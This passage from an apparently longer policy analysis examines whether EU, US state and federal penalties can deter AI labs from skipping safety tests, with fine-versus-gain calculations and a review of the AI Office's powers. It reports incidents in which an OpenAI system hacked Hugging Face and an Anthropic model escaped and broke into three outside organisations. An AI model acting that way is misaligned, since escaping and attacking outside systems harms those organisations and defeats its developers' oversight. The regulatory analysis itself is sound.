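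A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would go further. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

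The proposed daily penalty grows with the length of a head start, but much more slowly than the payoff. At the middle estimate of $360 million for a month's lead, each day of lead is worth about $12 million, 48 times the penalty. A lab that released a model four weeks early and then ran the overdue test could owe $7 million for a single violation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits, according to Gan. The government's advance checks of new models are also voluntary. Newsday reported that an executive order set up a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. A lab that declined would gain about the same four weeks as the hypothetical lab, without breaking any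 rule.

A lab would risk more by lying to those officials than by declining to take part. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a felony, so a lab that gave officials faked test results could be fined up to twice its gain if prosecutors could prove both the lie and the gain.

Congress could also remove the state penalties. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, includes sections on frontier transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers. According to Mills, it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on developers, so the draft could override both. A White House proposal would also override state laws, according to the *White House National Policy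 Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The proposal was not in force when AGORA recorded it in July.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Highest penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover cap |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | Fixed |
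| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fixed |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Proposed | $250,000 per violation per day | Fixed daily sum |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | No penalty |

### Eleven days of turnover

Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of sales. If a violation gains a lab the equivalent of D days of turnover, the largest possible EU fine offsets the gain only if the detection probability, q, satisfies

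q ≥ D/11

The maximum fine therefore cannot offset a gain worth more than eleven days of sales, even if the Commission catches every violation. If the probability of detection is 25 percent, that threshold falls to less than three days. The hypothetical lab, with $5 billion in annual sales, gained $200 million by skipping the test, or nearly 15 days of sales. It could be fined at most $150 million, so it would still come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

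OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The cap depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, so if the Commission fined OpenAI in 2026, the fine could be at most $390 million. The middle estimate of the gain from a month's lead is $360 million, so the maximum fine would offset that gain only if OpenAI had at least a 92 percent chance of paying it.

OpenAI has grown quickly since 2025, and a fine decided later would have a higher ceiling. The table therefore also includes a lab with $50 billion in turnover and Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had sales of roughly $400 billion in 2025. It shows the lowest detection probability at which the largest possible fine would offset each gain:

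| Gain from a month's lead | OpenAI, $13 billion turnover | Lab with $50 billion turnover | Alphabet, $400 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 million (low) | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $360 million (middle) | 92% | 24% | 3% |
| $2.75 billion (high) | Never | Never | 23% |
| $10 billion (one extra point of chance at a $1 trillion prize) | Never | Never | 83% |

The cap could deter Alphabet in every row, at least on paper, because most of its turnover comes from advertising, which is unrelated to the violation. An independent lab competing for the same lead would face a fine one-thirtieth the size. Alphabet might also dispute the figure, because Article 101 refers to the turnover of the model's provider and doesn't specify whether a parent company's sales count.

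The encouraging figures in the middle column assume that the value of a month's lead stays constant as the lab grows. If a lab's turnover and its gain from each early release both quadruple, the gain still equals the same number of days of turnover, and the required detection probability doesn't change. Growth makes the cap more effective only when the gain grows more slowly than turnover.

All these figures assume the Commission imposes the full 3 percent, which would be a bold choice for a first offence under a new law. If it fined OpenAI $130 million, a third of the maximum, the fine would not offset the middle gain even if detection were certain.

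Delay lowers the present value of a fine but may also raise its cap. At a return of 10 percent a year, a $390 million fine paid after five years is worth only about $242 million today, so a lab with the middle gain would still come out ahead even if detection were certain. But EU competition law uses turnover from the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. If the same reading applies here, the cap rises with the lab's sales during the case. If sales doubled every year for three years, the cap would be eight times as high, while the delay would reduce the value of the payment by only a quarter. The Commission would then have to defend basing the fine on sales eight times as large as when the lab broke the rule.

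A higher cap would deter the middle gain at a lower detection probability. The AI Act already allows fines of 7 percent of turnover for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. A 7 percent cap would cut the necessary detection probability from 92 to 40 percent, and antitrust law's 10 percent cap would cut it to 28 percent. If the detection probability were 25 percent, the fine would have to be about 11 percent of OpenAI's 2025 turnover.

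### Gains that never appear as profit

A turnover cap has a clear advantage over disgorgement because it works against a company that loses money. OpenAI reportedly spent billions of dollars more than it took in during 2025. If a court could take only net profits, and let a lab deduct the cost of training its models, the lab might have nothing to disgorge even after a very successful early release. Much of the benefit would instead be a higher valuation and cheaper fundraising.

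The gain from an early release can far exceed the fines. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in the spring of 2026, and by September it was reportedly seeking a much higher valuation. At the spring figure, an early release that raised the company's value by 0.05 percent would have made its owners about $425 million richer, which is more than the largest fine the Commission could have imposed based on OpenAI's 2025 turnover.

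When a lab raises $30 billion after an early launch, it gives investors shares in return, so its gain is only whatever the launch added to the price of those shares. If the launch let it sell them for 1 percent more than it otherwise could have, the gain is about $300 million. That 1 percent is hard to estimate because the price also reflects the lab's other products, its rivals' progress and market sentiment. A private lab may sell shares only a few times a year, which leaves a court with very few prices to compare.

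The law sometimes takes gains from shares. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and any profit from selling its shares in the year after the false report. A testing law could likewise make executives repay profit from shares they sold in the year after they approved an untested release. This would apply to the people who made the decision, and a court wouldn't have to work out how much of the share price came from the violation. It would miss executives who kept their shares, who may hold most of the gain in a fast-growing lab.

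A court could also make the lab pay in shares. The law professor John Coffee proposed such "equity fines" in 1981 for companies that couldn't afford a large enough fine in cash. The company would issue new shares to a public fund, which would reduce the existing owners' stake without taking money the company needs to operate.

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and skipping a test raises its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by one percentage point, for an expected gain of $10 billion. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the penalty must be $40 billion to offset that gain. Most labs couldn't pay that in cash, but this lab could pay it by issuing new shares equal to 4 percent of the company after the issue.

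Paying in shares would also ease the choice between expected and realised gain. The court would only need to estimate the violation's value at the time of the penalty, and the amount the owners ultimately gave up would rise or fall with the company's value. The fund's 4 percent stake would be worth $120 billion if the lab won the race and was worth $3 trillion, and nothing if the lab failed.

The estimate would still be the hard part with an equity fine. The fine would also fall on whoever owns the company when the court acts, including employees and investors who bought shares at a price that already reflected the early release. Those who sold beforehand would keep their gains. A government that owned 4 percent of a lab would profit from its success, which would create a conflict of interest when it decides whether to delay the lab's next model. Making the shares non-voting and selling them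 quickly would reduce that conflict. None of the laws or bills in the table provides for payment in shares.

### What the AI Office can find out

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but it is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave an earlier count of 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff. The office also gets some help from a panel of 60 independent experts, whose duties include alerting it to systemic risks (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

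On paper, the office can inspect a model closely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the office request a model's source code and weights, and the same access the developer's own employees have. The office can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A lab that faked an evaluation would risk being caught if the Commission repeated it.

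Repeating an evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the lab tested it before release. The office needs records to establish that, and it has begun to ask for them. According to Mills, it sent information requests on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on September 1. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Questions about external evaluation are the most likely to expose a skipped test. Refusing to answer is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

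The first serious inquiries concern OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and a similar escape that summer, in which an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation on October 14. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

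Both companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so the cases provide little evidence of how likely a lab that keeps quiet is to be caught. Members of the Scientific Panel have raised concerns that many other incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. A skipped test would be easier to hide than an attack on another company, because nobody outside the lab would notice it.

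Whistleblowers could narrow that gap. SB 53's fines are tiny, but it protects employees of AI companies who report dangers, which may help other authorities discover violations. A report from an engineer in California could prompt the Commission to request the lab's test records and, if they were missing, impose a much larger fine.

The Commission must also win the case, and the AI Act may not cover the incidents it is investigating. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both escapes happened before the models went on sale. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official offered a narrower theory that the Act doesn't govern testing but becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

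The official's theory would leave a large gap even if the courts accepted it. A lab that skipped its safety tests and used the new model only for its own research would probably stay outside the Act as long as nothing escaped. This kind of head start is also the most likely to compound. The Act only partly reaches older models, too. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027. That gives a lab a reason to present a new release as an update to an old one.

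Suppose the AI Office had a 60 percent chance of discovering a skipped test and a 50 percent chance of successfully defending the fine in court. The lab would then have a 30 percent chance of paying, and the maximum fine would offset a gain of about three days' turnover. For OpenAI in 2025, that is $117 million, less than a third of the middle estimate of what a month's lead is worth.

Time limits constrain the Commission less than they did the SEC in the Kokesh case. The five-year limit on fines runs from the violation, or from its end if the conduct continues. Each formal request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. But the period runs even if the Commission doesn't know about the violation, so a lab that kept a single skipped test secret for five years could no longer be fined for it.

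American regulators are looking at the same incidents. The FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents on October 14, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The documents could help show what the labs tested and when. But the *AMG* ruling reduced the agency's power to take money from companies over any violations it finds.

### Keeping an untested model off the market

The European Commission's strongest power may be to limit a model's availability rather than to fine its developer. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The July procedure also lets it order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this when there is initial evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

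An order issued before the release would remove the head start in Europe without anyone having to calculate its value. But the order might not survive a legal challenge, because the interim power appears in a procedural regulation that the Commission wrote, while Article 93 of the Act refers only to requesting measures. A lab could argue, as Illumina successfully did over its purchase of Grail, that the Commission had claimed an authority the law didn't give it.

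A lab might also ignore a request to withdraw a model, since the fine for refusing has the same 3 percent cap. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, withdrawing its only product there for four weeks would cost it less than six days of worldwide turnover, compared with about 11 days for the maximum fine. If the withdrawal lasted longer than about 55 days, paying the fine would be cheaper, unless the Commission could impose it repeatedly.

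The Commission's power to withdraw a model also covers only the EU market, so it can cancel only the European part of a head start. The ban on McCain's spiral fries, by contrast, was worldwide. If the hypothetical lab made a fifth of its $200 million gain in the EU, a fully effective withdrawal would take back $40 million. Adding the maximum fine of $150 million would still leave the lab $10 million ahead, even if the Commission were certain to catch it.
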